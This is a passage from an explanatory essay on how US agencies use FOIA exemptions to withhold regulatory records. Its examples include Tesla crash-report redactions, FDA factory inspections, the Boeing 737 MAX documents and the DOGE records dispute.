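More recent rulings mostly depend on how specific the agency was. In September 2025, a judge accepted the Securities and Exchange Commission's claim of harm for advice on a particular rule, but not where the agency referred only to "various rulemakings" (Department of Justice, *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC*, 2025). In August 2026, another judge upheld redactions to a report on shrinking the U.S. Agency for Global Media because the redacted parts were proposals still subject to review (Law.co,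 *National Public Radio, Inc.*, 2026).

A convincing claim of harm does not by itself justify withholding a whole document. In *David Rudometkin v. United States* (June 2025), the D.C. Circuit judges thought it "manifest" that releasing the Army's deliberations over its choice of a chief trial judge would cause harm. But they sent the case back because the government had not shown that it had released everything it could separate from the exempt material. Judges must check this even if the requester does not ask, according to the Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025).

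### One memo, sentence by sentence

Suppose an engineer at a car regulator sends the head of the defects office a short memo about brake failures in a van. The office never opens an investigation. Two years later, after a fatal crash, a journalist requests the memo.

| Sentence in the memo | Likely result under Exemption 5 |
|---|---|
| "We have received 212 complaints of brake failure, 31 of them reporting injuries." | Release. The agency collected these facts, and counting them involves no advice. |
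| "That is four times the rate for similar vans." | Probably release. The agency could argue that choosing the "similar" vans took judgement. |
| "I suspect that the brake hoses crack in cold weather." | Probably withhold, as an opinion meant to help the office decide. |
| "I recommend a recall." | Withhold, if the agency can show foreseeable harm. |
| "On 3 March, my manager refused and told me to close the file." | Probably release, as an account of an event and an instruction. |
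| "Please overrule her." | Probably withhold, as part of the debate. |

The sentence about the manager is the most valuable to the journalist and the one the agency would most likely fight to withhold. A recent ruling favours release. *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) reports that a judge found the Air Force had wrongly redacted superiors' directives to subordinates and passages that merely recounted events. The agency could reply that the manager gave only a preliminary view and that the head of the office still had to decide. The engineer treats the question as open in the last sentence, which supports that reply.

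To withhold the recommendation, the agency might argue that engineers will stop putting such advice in writing if carmakers' lawyers can quote it against the regulator. That argument is specific enough to have a good chance of succeeding. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024), Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit found that the government had met the harm standard and let it withhold asylum officers' written recommendations on whether to grant asylum.

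The journalist would then have the injury count, the date and the refusal, which is strong evidence that the office knew of the danger and chose not to act. The journalist would not learn that the engineer wanted a recall, or why the manager said no. If the manager explained her decision when she closed the file, the journalist has a good claim to that explanation under *Sears*, so it is worth requesting the closing memo by name. The office could still withhold the van maker's data or the engineer's name under other exemptions.

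### Candour and its costs

The usual argument for the privilege is that officials give better advice when they don't expect it to become public. In *Sears*, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's remark that officials already had enough reasons for "playing it safe". This argument seems strongest for advice that might later look foolish. An engineer who thinks the evidence doesn't justify a recall may be reluctant to write that down if a later crash could make her notorious. If engineers write down only cautious advice, the decision-maker won't see the case against a recall.

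The argument that disclosure discourages candour is weaker for an engineer who recommends a recall, because she may be glad for the public to know, just as some government staff tell PEER which documents to request. The Court thought that employees would welcome publicity for advice the agency adopted. It based its claim about candour on "human experience" rather than on measurements of what officials write when they expect disclosure.

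Naming the advisers may add to the pressure on them. In May 2025 an appeals court ruled in favour of revealing who had worked on a policy, and a comment in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, warns that the ruling may strengthen agencies' case for withholding what those people wrote.

The privilege also prevents some public confusion. Someone who read only the 2013 wildlife drafts might think the EPA had adopted a rule its own experts considered dangerous, when it had actually changed the rule. But an agency could avoid this by releasing the draft with the final opinion and a note on what changed.

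Withholding internal advice leaves the public least informed when the agency did nothing. A regulator that issues a rule normally has to explain it in public, so readers lose only the earlier debate. If it does not act, the internal advice may be the only explanation anyone wrote. Withholding that advice can also hurt the agency, because outsiders may assume negligence when officials had a good reason. Rollman and colleagues acknowledged this possibility about the FDA's handling of fentanyl.

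### Redactions compared with the originals

Requesters normally can't tell whether an agency has misused Exemption 5, because they can't see the redacted text. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform was able to check emails from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. It had both the redacted copies that the FCC had released under FOIA and the full text that the FCC had given Congress. The committee's 2016 report sets out more than 200 comparisons of the two.

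In one exchange from 23 April 2014, FCC staff discussed how to answer a press inquiry. They had the final wording by 5:33 p.m. and made it public ten minutes later, but the FCC redacted even that wording. In another email, the chairman, Tom Wheeler, repeated earlier statements and summarised public documents for White House staff. The FCC blacked out most of the message and its sender's name.

In these examples, the FCC withheld material that was neither advice nor secret. The committee was investigating the FCC and chose which emails to highlight, so the examples don't show how often agencies do this. The committee also conceded that courts disagreed about whether agencies could withhold discussions of press statements, and the FCC might have been able to withhold some of the earlier messages under Millett's later ruling. None of the highlighted emails concerned a danger to the public.

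The committee also quotes a government employee's remark about the White House, "We live in constant fear of upsetting the WH". National Archives staff blacked it out in every copy but one, which they missed by accident. The committee relied on an Associated Press account and doesn't say which exemption the staff cited. The remark would have embarrassed the agency, but it might also have come from a frank internal discussion of the kind Exemption 5 protects.

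Agencies sometimes misdescribe what they withhold. The Department of Justice said that a 2019 memo to Attorney General William Barr was advice on whether the evidence in the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, would support charging President Trump. A judge read the memo and found that the department had never considered a charge. The memo was about what to tell Congress and the public. The D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected the privilege claim because the department had tied it to the wrong decision, though the claim might have succeeded if the department had described the memo accurately.

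In another case, the department's Criminal Division withheld three records in full under Exemption 5. A court rejected the claim for two of them and asked for more justification for the third. In a January 2026 letter to the requester, the Department of Justice (2026) dropped the claim for all three and released them with limited redactions for personal privacy. It chose not to defend withholding the third record, so at least that one probably never needed Exemption 5's protection.

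## Withholding information that companies supply

Exemption 5 covers what officials write to one another. Much of the rest of a regulator's file comes from the companies it oversees, and Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold a good deal of that too.

Regulators depend on company data because they can test only a small fraction of the products they regulate. In a bulletin on lawsuit settlements, NHTSA (2016) acknowledged that it relies largely on manufacturers' reports to find car defects, and that manufacturers sometimes file required reports late or not at all. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced an audit of Tesla after staff found numerous crash reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes. Anyone investigating whether a regulator understood a hazard usually needs the same data.

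Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects other information, but only if the agency proves that it is commercial or financial, came from a person or company outside the agency, and is privileged or confidential. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, withheld records about industry groups and an insurance policy. In May 2026, a federal appeals court found that only some of those records were commercial or financial, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026). Most disputes, though, are about the word "confidential".

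### How a company can block a release

Companies often claim confidentiality before anyone files a request. In March 2026, Tesla sent NHTSA data on eight crashes with a covering letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Tesla stated that it customarily keeps such information private and that release would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing how its software works and how it investigates crashes.

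If a journalist then asks for that data and NHTSA thinks it may have to release any of it, the agency notifies Tesla, which can explain, ideally passage by passage, why the material is confidential. If NHTSA rejects the objection, it must tell Tesla why and give the company some warning before the release date. The journalist normally takes no part in this exchange.

Tesla could use that warning period to file a "reverse" FOIA suit, in which a company asks a court to stop an agency from releasing records. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA gives companies no right to secrecy, because its exemptions allow but don't require agencies to withhold records. But the Court let companies argue that a release would break another law, usually the Trade Secrets Act. Under that Act, a federal official who discloses confidential business information without legal authority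 can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be removed from the job.

Sunoco Pipeline used this route against the Department of Transportation, which had decided to release some of the company's modelling data. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline L.P. v. DOT*, a judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2023, finding that Sunoco had adequately alleged a violation of the Trade Secrets Act. The Chamber, a business lobby, had filed a brief supporting that outcome.

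Courts have generally read the Trade Secrets Act to cover at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency has little discretion to release material that meets the exemption. Prosecutions are rare, but officials still have more reason to withhold records than to release them. Wrongly releasing a record risks a lawsuit from the company and, in theory, a criminal charge, while officials seldom face consequences for wrongly withholding one.

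### What makes information confidential

For 45 years, most courts used a test from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), in which a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

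Requesters could dispute the second part, competitive harm. In 1983, the D.C. Circuit ruled that this meant harm from rivals using the information, so embarrassing publicity and annoyed customers did not count. In 2006, a judge told NHTSA to reconsider a regulation that kept tyre-safety data secret on grounds of competitive harm (Reporters Committee, *Tire Safety Data Should Be Public, Judge Says*, 2006).

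In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court replaced the test. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamps. A trial judge ordered the data released because the department had not shown that any competitive harm would be "substantial". The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association intervened and appealed, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

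The association won, 6 to 3. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA, and that the statute's text does not mention competitive harm. The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports the holding that business information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Because of "at least", it is still unclear whether a company needs that assurance. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three, agreed that "substantial" harm was too high a bar but would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

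Agencies still have to prove that a company keeps the information private. FOIA Advisor's digest *Court opinions* (2026) describes a case in which the National Cancer Institute withheld records about a retracted journal article. In March 2026, the judge found that the institute had not justified the withholding, because its witness had not explained how they knew the journal's privacy practices. The judge let the institute try again with more evidence, which the company can easily supply in most cases.

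The two tests lead to different results for the mileage data behind NHTSA's 40% claim about Autosteer. Under *National Parks*, the agency's case for secrecy was weak. Quality Control Systems Corp. notes that the data ended in July 2016 and that Tesla announced substantial changes to Autopilot's hardware that October. By the time NHTSA refused the request in 2017, a rival could have learned little from the data except how often airbags deployed in older Teslas. Under *Argus Leader*, how little a rival could learn hardly matters. Tesla had not published each car's mileage readings and NHTSA had granted them confidential treatment, so they would probably count as confidential.

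### The dispute over foreseeable harm

An agency can withhold a company's confidential information only if it foresees that release would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects. Courts disagree about what that interest is. In a 2019 case about a defence contractor's records, a California judge held that the exemption protects secrecy itself. On that view, every release of confidential information causes harm, so the foreseeable harm standard adds no further requirement.

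Other judges require harm to the company's business. The federal appeals court in New York did so in 2022, when Seife, the journalism professor, sued the FDA for trial records on a muscular dystrophy drug. The court accepted his argument for this requirement but ruled against him because the manufacturer had shown that competitors could use the material. Judges in Washington, where requesters file many of their suits, have often used Breyer's phrase "genuine harm". The majority rejected Breyer's test in *Argus Leader*, but the 2016 amendments, which did not apply to the newspaper's much older request, have partly restored it.

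The government also argues that the standard does not apply where another law forbids release, and that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law. If courts accepted this argument, the standard would not help people requesting company data.

A requester who asked for Whitfield's spreadsheet today would probably get it, though perhaps only after suing, because ten-year-old readings seem unlikely to hurt Tesla. But Tesla has argued in court that competitors could use its crash data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. Current mileage readings alongside airbag deployments would help them do that. NHTSA would probably withhold this year's figures and would have a good chance of winning if sued, so the public could check an official safety claim only once it was out of date.

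### Tesla's crash narratives

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. Each report includes a short written account of the crash. Tesla marked its accounts as confidential business information, and NHTSA published the reports with the accounts blacked out.

The Washington Post sued for the missing details in 2024. On 25 March 2026, in the ruling that Mealey's reported the following month, the judge divided the material like this, according to FOIA Advisor:

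| Information | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's written accounts of crashes | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Whether the car was operating where Tesla designed the system to work | Undecided, because the parties dispute whether release would cause harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA has not shown that it is confidential |
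| Exact crash locations | Undecided, because the judge wanted more evidence about privacy |

The Post argued that Tesla drivers can already see some of this data in their cars or on their phones. The judge replied that the same data could still be confidential when a company submits it in bulk. She also ruled that confidentiality depends on how the company itself treats the information, not on how its industry does. This rewards the most secretive company, because Tesla's claim that its crash accounts are confidential is no weaker when other carmakers publish theirs. A requester might still cite those published accounts to argue that release does little harm.

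NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, which also helped the company because the judge found that it had reasonably come to rely on this practice. Torque News reports that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, warned Congress in 2023 that the redactions might cover more than business information.

In May 2026, Tesla itself released some of the accounts, removing the redactions from all 17 of its reports on crashes involving its driverless-taxi system, according to Electrek. Most of the crashes were not the system's fault, although a few were worrying, so the redactions had mostly hidden information that made Tesla look better. The release also makes it harder for Tesla to argue that it customarily keeps such accounts private, at least for its taxis.

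The company has not done the same for the far more numerous crashes involving Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the systems in customers' cars. Electrek found that, as of about September 2026, Tesla was still redacting 99.9% of its accounts of these crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none. One report describes a fatal crash of a 2025 Model 3 at 104 mph on what Tesla classed as a "street". According to Electrek, Tesla confirmed that one of its driver-assistance systems was on, but redacted the account of the crash, the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. Readers therefore can't tell whether the software accelerated the car, the driver pressed the accelerator, or something else happened.

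In their June letter (Sen. Markey's office, 2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allows these redactions. They pointed out that the agency reviews confidentiality claims and appears to have the power to reject them. After the March ruling, though, NHTSA could expect a reverse suit if it rejected one.

### Drug names on factory inspections

The FDA releases inspection reports on foreign factories that make medicines for the United States, but blacks out the drug names. In October 2025, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described a plant that kept shipping drugs to the United States, though readers of its inspection report could not tell which ones. Peter Lurie, a former senior FDA official, told ProPublica that without the drug's name, a report is a "vague accusation on which nobody can act".

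According to KFF Health News' *FDA Redacts Names Of Drugs From Reports On Contaminated Factories*, the FDA says naming the drugs would violate federal law on confidential commercial information. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says no specific rule requires the redaction. They could both be right, since the Trade Secrets Act doesn't mention drug names but would forbid their release if they were confidential. Whether they are confidential depends on the company. Some drug makers may hide which factory makes which pill so that rivals can't learn about their suppliers. A company that prints the factory's address on the box has little basis for calling that link confidential, though labels often omit the address.

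The harm argument is also weaker than for Tesla's software. A manufacturer might well lose sales if pharmacists learned that its pills came from a filthy plant, but it would lose them because customers reacted to the news rather than because a rival used secret information. Under the 1983 ruling, such a loss would not have counted as competitive harm. Courts have not settled whether it counts under the foreseeable harm standard.

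Releasing the names could also lead patients to stop taking a drug they need, even if only one batch was affected or the inspector's complaint had nothing to do with their pills. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug safety at the FDA for many years, favours releasing the names but told ProPublica she doubts the reports are much use. A pharmacist could still use a name to choose another supplier.

ProPublica sued the FDA in June 2025 over four requests from the previous year, including one for records that would identify drugs from some of India's most troubled factories. ProPublica also sued, with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, for test results on crumbling foam in Philips breathing machines. The FDA blacked out more than 1,000 pages, although it had already summarised the results in public, ProPublica reported. The summaries don't reveal everything in the tests, but they make it hard to claim that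 all of it was secret.

### The Boeing 737 MAX documents

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing modified it. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the documents the FAA had relied on. The agency found about 100 and withheld or redacted most of them, according to Fierce Electronics.

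The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FAA on 30 June 2023. *Court opinion issued June 30, 2023* (Blutstein, 2023) lists four arguments that the judges rejected, three of which matter well beyond aviation.

Both the FAA and Boeing had promised to be open about the review. The judges found these promises too general to count as a commitment to release particular documents. So a regulator can promise the public "transparency" after a disaster without weakening the company's claim to secrecy.

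Flyers Rights also wanted the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions. The court agreed that an agency can often release at least part of such comments. But the FAA had explained that these would reveal Boeing's technical data and its methods of meeting the safety rules, according to Justia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). The exemption can therefore keep some of a regulator's criticism secret, as well as the company's data.

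The group's boldest argument was that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become part of the law. An agency may not regulate by "secret law", and any test the FAA accepts as proof that a plane is safe in effect defines what the rule requires. According to the Justice Department's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), the judges observed that no court had ever used this doctrine to limit Exemption 4, and they did not do so either.

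An engineer outside the FAA therefore can't use FOIA to check the approval the way Whitfield checked NHTSA's crash rates. In *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023), FlyersRights president Paul Hudson complained that independent experts still could not assess the plane.

European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews of the changes before letting the plane fly again, and the FAA published a long summary of its work. Foreign regulators can study Boeing's data without publishing it, which gives Boeing less reason to resist. But they work closely with the FAA and manufacturers, and the public can't check their work either. The ruling matters most for products that no second regulator examines.

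### Secrecy rules in other laws

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute tells agencies to keep secret. The statute must either leave the agency no discretion or describe the kind of information it may withhold, and any such statute passed since late 2009 must mention Exemption 3 by name. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted.

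Exemption 3 is harder to challenge than Exemption 4 because the foreseeable harm standard does not apply to it. According to FOIA Advisor, one judge repeated his view in April 2026 that an agency need not release even the harmless parts of a record it properly withholds under Exemption 3.

For product safety, the most important of these secrecy rules is section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods such as toys, cots and treadmills. Before it releases information that identifies a product's manufacturer, it must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the release is fair. It must normally send the information to the company and wait 15 days. If the CPSC rejects the company's objections, the company gets at least five more days, in which it can sue. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled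 in a case about accidents involving television sets that these duties also apply to FOIA requests.

Stricter limits apply to the defect reports that companies must file. The CPSC generally can't release these reports unless the company agrees, the agency has taken formal action or reached a settlement, or the agency finds that public safety requires disclosure. A parent may therefore be unable to find out that a manufacturer has already reported a dangerous cot to the government.

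The Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper made by Fisher-Price, shows how much withholding this information can matter. On 5 April 2019, the CPSC and the company jointly warned parents to stop using it once a baby could roll over, citing ten deaths. Three days later, Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. The magazine had data identifying the manufacturer only because the CPSC had mistakenly sent it without the usual redactions. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April. The timing strongly suggests that publicity sped up the recall, although paediatricians were also demanding one by then.

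The CPSC can shorten Section 6(b)'s waiting period if it finds that public health and safety require it, so the section wasn't the only reason for the delay. In April 2021, after a child had died, the agency warned parents about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill over the company's objections. Peloton called the warning misleading but recalled the machine less than three weeks later. To issue a warning like this, the agency has to be willing to risk a dispute with the company.

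The rule also has a fair purpose, because an early complaint may blame the wrong product and a small manufacturer might not survive a false accusation from the government. Congress compromised in 2008 by telling the CPSC to set up a public database of consumers' complaints, which is exempt from the ordinary section 6(b) procedure. Companies can reply there, but they can't keep a report out merely by objecting. The database doesn't include the defect reports that companies file, so the evidence a manufacturer has gathered about its own product usually stays hidden.

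### Would companies share less?

Companies' best argument for secrecy is that if they expect regulators to publish what they submit, they will submit less, and regulators will miss more hazards. This argument is most convincing for voluntary reports. An airline that shares data on near misses gives the FAA information it might not otherwise get, and since 1996 a federal statute has let the agency promise to keep such reports secret. Airlines' wide participation fits the argument, but nobody knows how many would have taken part without the promise.

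There is little direct evidence on whether *Argus Leader* made companies more willing to share information. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) says only that the ruling could "possibly" have this effect on some companies, and it cites no measurements.

The argument is weaker where the law compels companies to report. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota keep filing crash reports even though anyone can read their descriptions of the crashes. Tesla had almost all of its descriptions blacked out and still filed many reports months late. In the Autosteer investigation, NHTSA kept Tesla's answer confidential but still didn't get the odometer readings it had asked for. These few cases give no sign that secrecy improves reporting, though they can't prove that it makes reporting worse.

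Publicity might still affect what companies write. A lawyer who knows that journalists will read a crash report may cut it to two bland sentences, which would satisfy the rule but give the regulator very little information. Because Tesla changed its policy on its driverless taxis, researchers could check whether the accounts it has filed since May 2026 leave out more than the 17 it wrote when it expected secrecy.

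## Investigations, national security and bodies outside the Act

The exemptions for business secrets and internal advice usually cover only part of a regulator's file. Other provisions can let the regulator withhold the whole file, sometimes for years, and some bodies that shape regulation don't have to answer requests at all.

### Open investigations

Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law enforcement, including civil and regulatory cases as well as criminal ones. Under part (A), an agency may withhold these records if release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings. The agency must show that a proceeding is under way or likely, and that release would harm it, for instance by revealing to a company how much investigators already know.

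The agency doesn't have to make this case for each document. In *NLRB v. Robbins Tire & Rubber Co.* (1978), a tyre maker facing a labour hearing asked for the witnesses' statements. The Supreme Court let the NLRB withhold them as a group, because an employer could pressure workers before they testified. Agencies now commonly sort a file into categories, such as witness statements or test results, and explain what harm releasing each category could cause.

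This protection ends when the proceedings do, so a regulator's inaction can be harder to uncover when it leaves an inquiry open than when it closes it. Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry into a van's brakes and then neglects it for five years. It can withhold the file that would reveal the neglect for as long as the inquiry is nominally open. If it had dropped the inquiry after a year, it would have lost the exemption.

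Courts do set some limits. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit rejected the Justice Department's vague claim that proceedings connected to its investigation of Tom DeLay, a former House majority leader, were still pending. A requester can also ask for the letters that the regulator sent to the van maker. The company has already read them, so it would learn nothing new from their release, and their dates would show when the regulator last acted.

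### Investigative techniques

Part (E) of Exemption 7 protects the techniques and guidelines that investigators use. It made up 23.45% of all exemption citations in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice, while part (A) made up 0.71%. Most part (E) citations probably come from immigration files, in which Homeland Security routinely blacks out database codes and screening notes. The percentages are a poor measure of how much material agencies withhold under each exemption, because agencies count an exemption once per request, whether they use it to remove one code or a thousand pages.

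Agencies can meet the standard for part (E) fairly easily. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit let the Internal Revenue Service withhold its guidelines for settling disputes over a type of tax shelter. The agency only had to show logically how releasing them might create a risk that people would get around the law.

A food or car regulator could make the same argument about whatever triggers a closer inspection. For example, if FSIS published the exact violation rate that puts a meat plant on its monthly list, a plant might aim to stay just below it. This concern is reasonable but hardly applies to old lists, including any that named the Boar's Head plant.

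### Bank examinations

Exemption 8 covers reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions, along with anything "related to" those reports. Courts read it very broadly. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit applied it to the Securities and Exchange Commission's reviews of an arbitration programme run by FINRA, the private body that oversees stockbrokers. The exemption accounted for only 0.02% of exemption citations in fiscal 2025, perhaps because experienced requesters don't ask for records they expect it to cover.

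The main argument for the bank examination exemption is that a published warning could cause a bank run. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day. The other argument is that banks are more candid with examiners who keep their information confidential. On that basis, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1980 that the exemption can still apply after a bank has closed.

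The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, could therefore have tried to keep its files secret. Instead, on 28 April 2023 it published a review of its own conduct, along with letters and examination findings that it would normally treat as confidential. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

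This is unusually good evidence that a regulator knew of a danger and did too little. It came out because the Federal Reserve chose to release it, and the Federal Reserve also chose which documents to publish. Michael Barr, who led the review, had been in charge of bank supervision there since July 2022, so he was partly judging his own department. The conclusions were too harsh for the review to be fairly called a whitewash, but outsiders could not use the Act to check what it left out. They also cannot find out how many warnings are unresolved at banks that are still open.

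### Classified records

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. In the early 1970s, Representative Patsy Mink and 32 other members of Congress sued for records on a planned nuclear test under an Alaskan island and its possible effects on the environment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not question the classification. Congress responded the next year by allowing judges to read classified records in private and decide whether they were properly classified.

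Judges still seldom overrule an agency. They give "substantial weight" to its sworn explanation and mostly check whether it is specific and plausible. Their caution makes sense, since a judge can't easily tell whether a dull technical detail would help a foreign intelligence service. The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying a record to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. But a record can be both embarrassing and dangerous to release, and a requester who can't read it will struggle to prove why officials classified it.

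Most safety regulators hold few classified records, and Exemption 1 made up 0.21% of citations. The exemption matters more for regulators of trade and technology. FOIA Advisor reports that in April 2026 a judge let the Commerce Department withhold final proposals to put foreign companies on its export-restriction list. The department argued that the proposals would reveal the targets of foreign intelligence work, among other things. The judge's deference was not automatic, since the government won only on a renewed motion, after further briefing.

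### Refusing to say whether records exist

Sometimes admitting that a record exists would reveal exempt information. In 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records about its attempts to stop news stories on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and agencies have called this a Glomar response ever since.

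Regulators also give Glomar responses, which refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws, generally may not disclose an open investigation without the consent of the person under investigation. Telling a requester that it had a file on a named candidate would disclose the investigation. In fiscal 2025, the FEC gave five full Glomar responses and nine partial ones, in which it answered the rest of the request. No comparable government-wide total exists, because the Department of Justice asks for the number only from agencies that track it.

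The FEC is supposed to keep its case files secret only temporarily. It publishes a redacted file within 30 days of telling the parties that their case is closed. But closing a case normally takes the votes of four commissioners, and the commission had fewer than four from May 2025 until at least the end of that fiscal year. Without four, it normally can't close cases, so it doesn't publish the files that would help the public judge its work.

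An agency can't give a Glomar response about records it has already officially acknowledged. A requester who receives one should therefore search the agency's press releases and officials' testimony for any mention of those records.

Three narrow "exclusions" go further and let an agency respond as if the records did not exist. They cover criminal investigations whose targets don't know about them, informants' files, and certain FBI records on spying and terrorism. Agencies used them 125 times in fiscal 2024 and 75 times in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure is about one use for every 11,000 requests they reviewed for exemptions, or 0.009%. The Department of Justice gives a higher rate, 0.015%, but seems to have calculated it from the 2024 figure.

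The Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates frauds that are often also crimes, accounted for 33 of the 75. Even at the SEC, a "no records" answer is far more likely to have an ordinary cause.

### Congress and the courts

The Act does not apply to Congress, the federal courts or the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. It may also not cover congressional documents held by agencies. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit held that the Senate's full report on the CIA's detention programme, about 6,700 pages long, still belonged to Congress although several agencies had copies.

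Congress can obtain much more than a requester can, as it did with the FCC's unredacted emails. Whether the public sees such material depends on the committee, and usually on which party runs it.

Courts have their own rules on access, which often favour disclosure. But when injured people sue a manufacturer, a judge's secrecy order may allow only the lawyers to see the company's internal test results. If no one passes the results to the regulator, the public can't get them through a FOIA request.

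### The president's advisers and DOGE

The Act applies to parts of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that supports the White House. CREW's *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026) traces how the courts decided which parts are covered. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Office of Science and Technology was covered because it evaluated federal programmes as well as advising the president. Congress added the Executive Office to the Act by name in 1974, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the Act does not cover the president's immediate staff or units whose only job is to advise and assist him.

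Judges now ask whether a unit has "substantial independent authority". They consider how closely it works with the president, what powers he has given it, and whether it has a structure of its own. The test comes from *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a case about President Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief. The task force reviewed agencies' rules and pressed for looser ones, but the D.C. Circuit held that it was not an agency. A White House body can therefore heavily influence regulators without having to answer requests. Its messages may still become public if they reach a covered agency, as the White House aide's complaint about the PFAS study did.

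The most important current dispute is about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), formally the U.S. DOGE Service. President Trump created it in January 2025 with Elon Musk in charge and ordered DOGE teams into every agency. DOGE helped cut thousands of federal jobs. CREW requested DOGE's organisation charts, financial disclosures and other records in January. DOGE refused, saying it was not an agency, and CREW sued in February.

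In March 2025, Judge Christopher Cooper found that DOGE was probably an agency. FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026) lists his reasons: the wording of the executive orders, statements by Trump and Musk, and the power DOGE had actually used. The government replied with a sworn statement from Amy Gleason, the acting administrator. According to CREW, she said that each agency controlled its own DOGE team and that her office had no authority. Cooper then ordered limited discovery, the exchange of evidence before a ruling, to test her account.

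The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that the district judge had gone too far by allowing questions about what DOGE recommended and whether agencies complied. It reasoned that a body doesn't become an agency just because people follow its advice. Three justices would have denied the government's request (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court sides with Trump in two DOGE suits*). CREW dropped those questions, and in July the D.C. Circuit allowed the rest: testimony from Gleason and a second DOGE representative, documents and written answers (CREW, *DC Circuit unanimously denies DOGE effort to block discovery*).

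The government appealed again, and on 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration's argument that DOGE is exempt* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports the government's argument that discovery intrudes on the confidentiality of presidential advisers. A ruling is likely next summer. It may not settle whether DOGE is an agency, because the questions in the U.S. DOGE Service's petition (2026) are about how much discovery a court may order.

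The government reasonably objects that discovery could give CREW much of what it wants before any court has decided that CREW is entitled to it. CREW answers that, without discovery, a president could put a powerful office in the White House, describe its powers vaguely and avoid the Act. That danger is real, because the legal test depends on what an office does and the government holds most of the evidence. Some such cases could still succeed if the government wins, since Cooper reached his first ruling from public orders and statements, without any discovery.

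If DOGE wins outright, its files will probably count as presidential records. The public can't request those until five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some of them for up to 12 years. But Gleason's account could also help requesters, because if the FDA controlled its own DOGE team, the team's emails should be FDA records, which anyone can request from the FDA.

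### Private bodies

The Act does not cover private organisations, even those that do research with public money. The leading case is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). University doctors had used about $15 million in federal grants to compare diabetes treatments in more than 1,000 patients. They reported that a common pill, tolbutamide, appeared to increase deaths from heart disease, and the FDA relied on their published findings when it proposed a warning label. Other doctors doubted the result and asked the government for the raw data.

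The Supreme Court ruled against them, 7 to 2. The government had paid for the study and had a right to obtain the data, but the majority held that the data were not agency records because no agency had ever used that right. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that data so important to a regulator's decision should be open to the public.

The ruling lets a regulator base a decision on a study that critics cannot check, as long as the regulator has not looked at the data either. If NHTSA had accepted Tesla's crash rates without asking for mileage, Whitfield would have had no mileage data to request.

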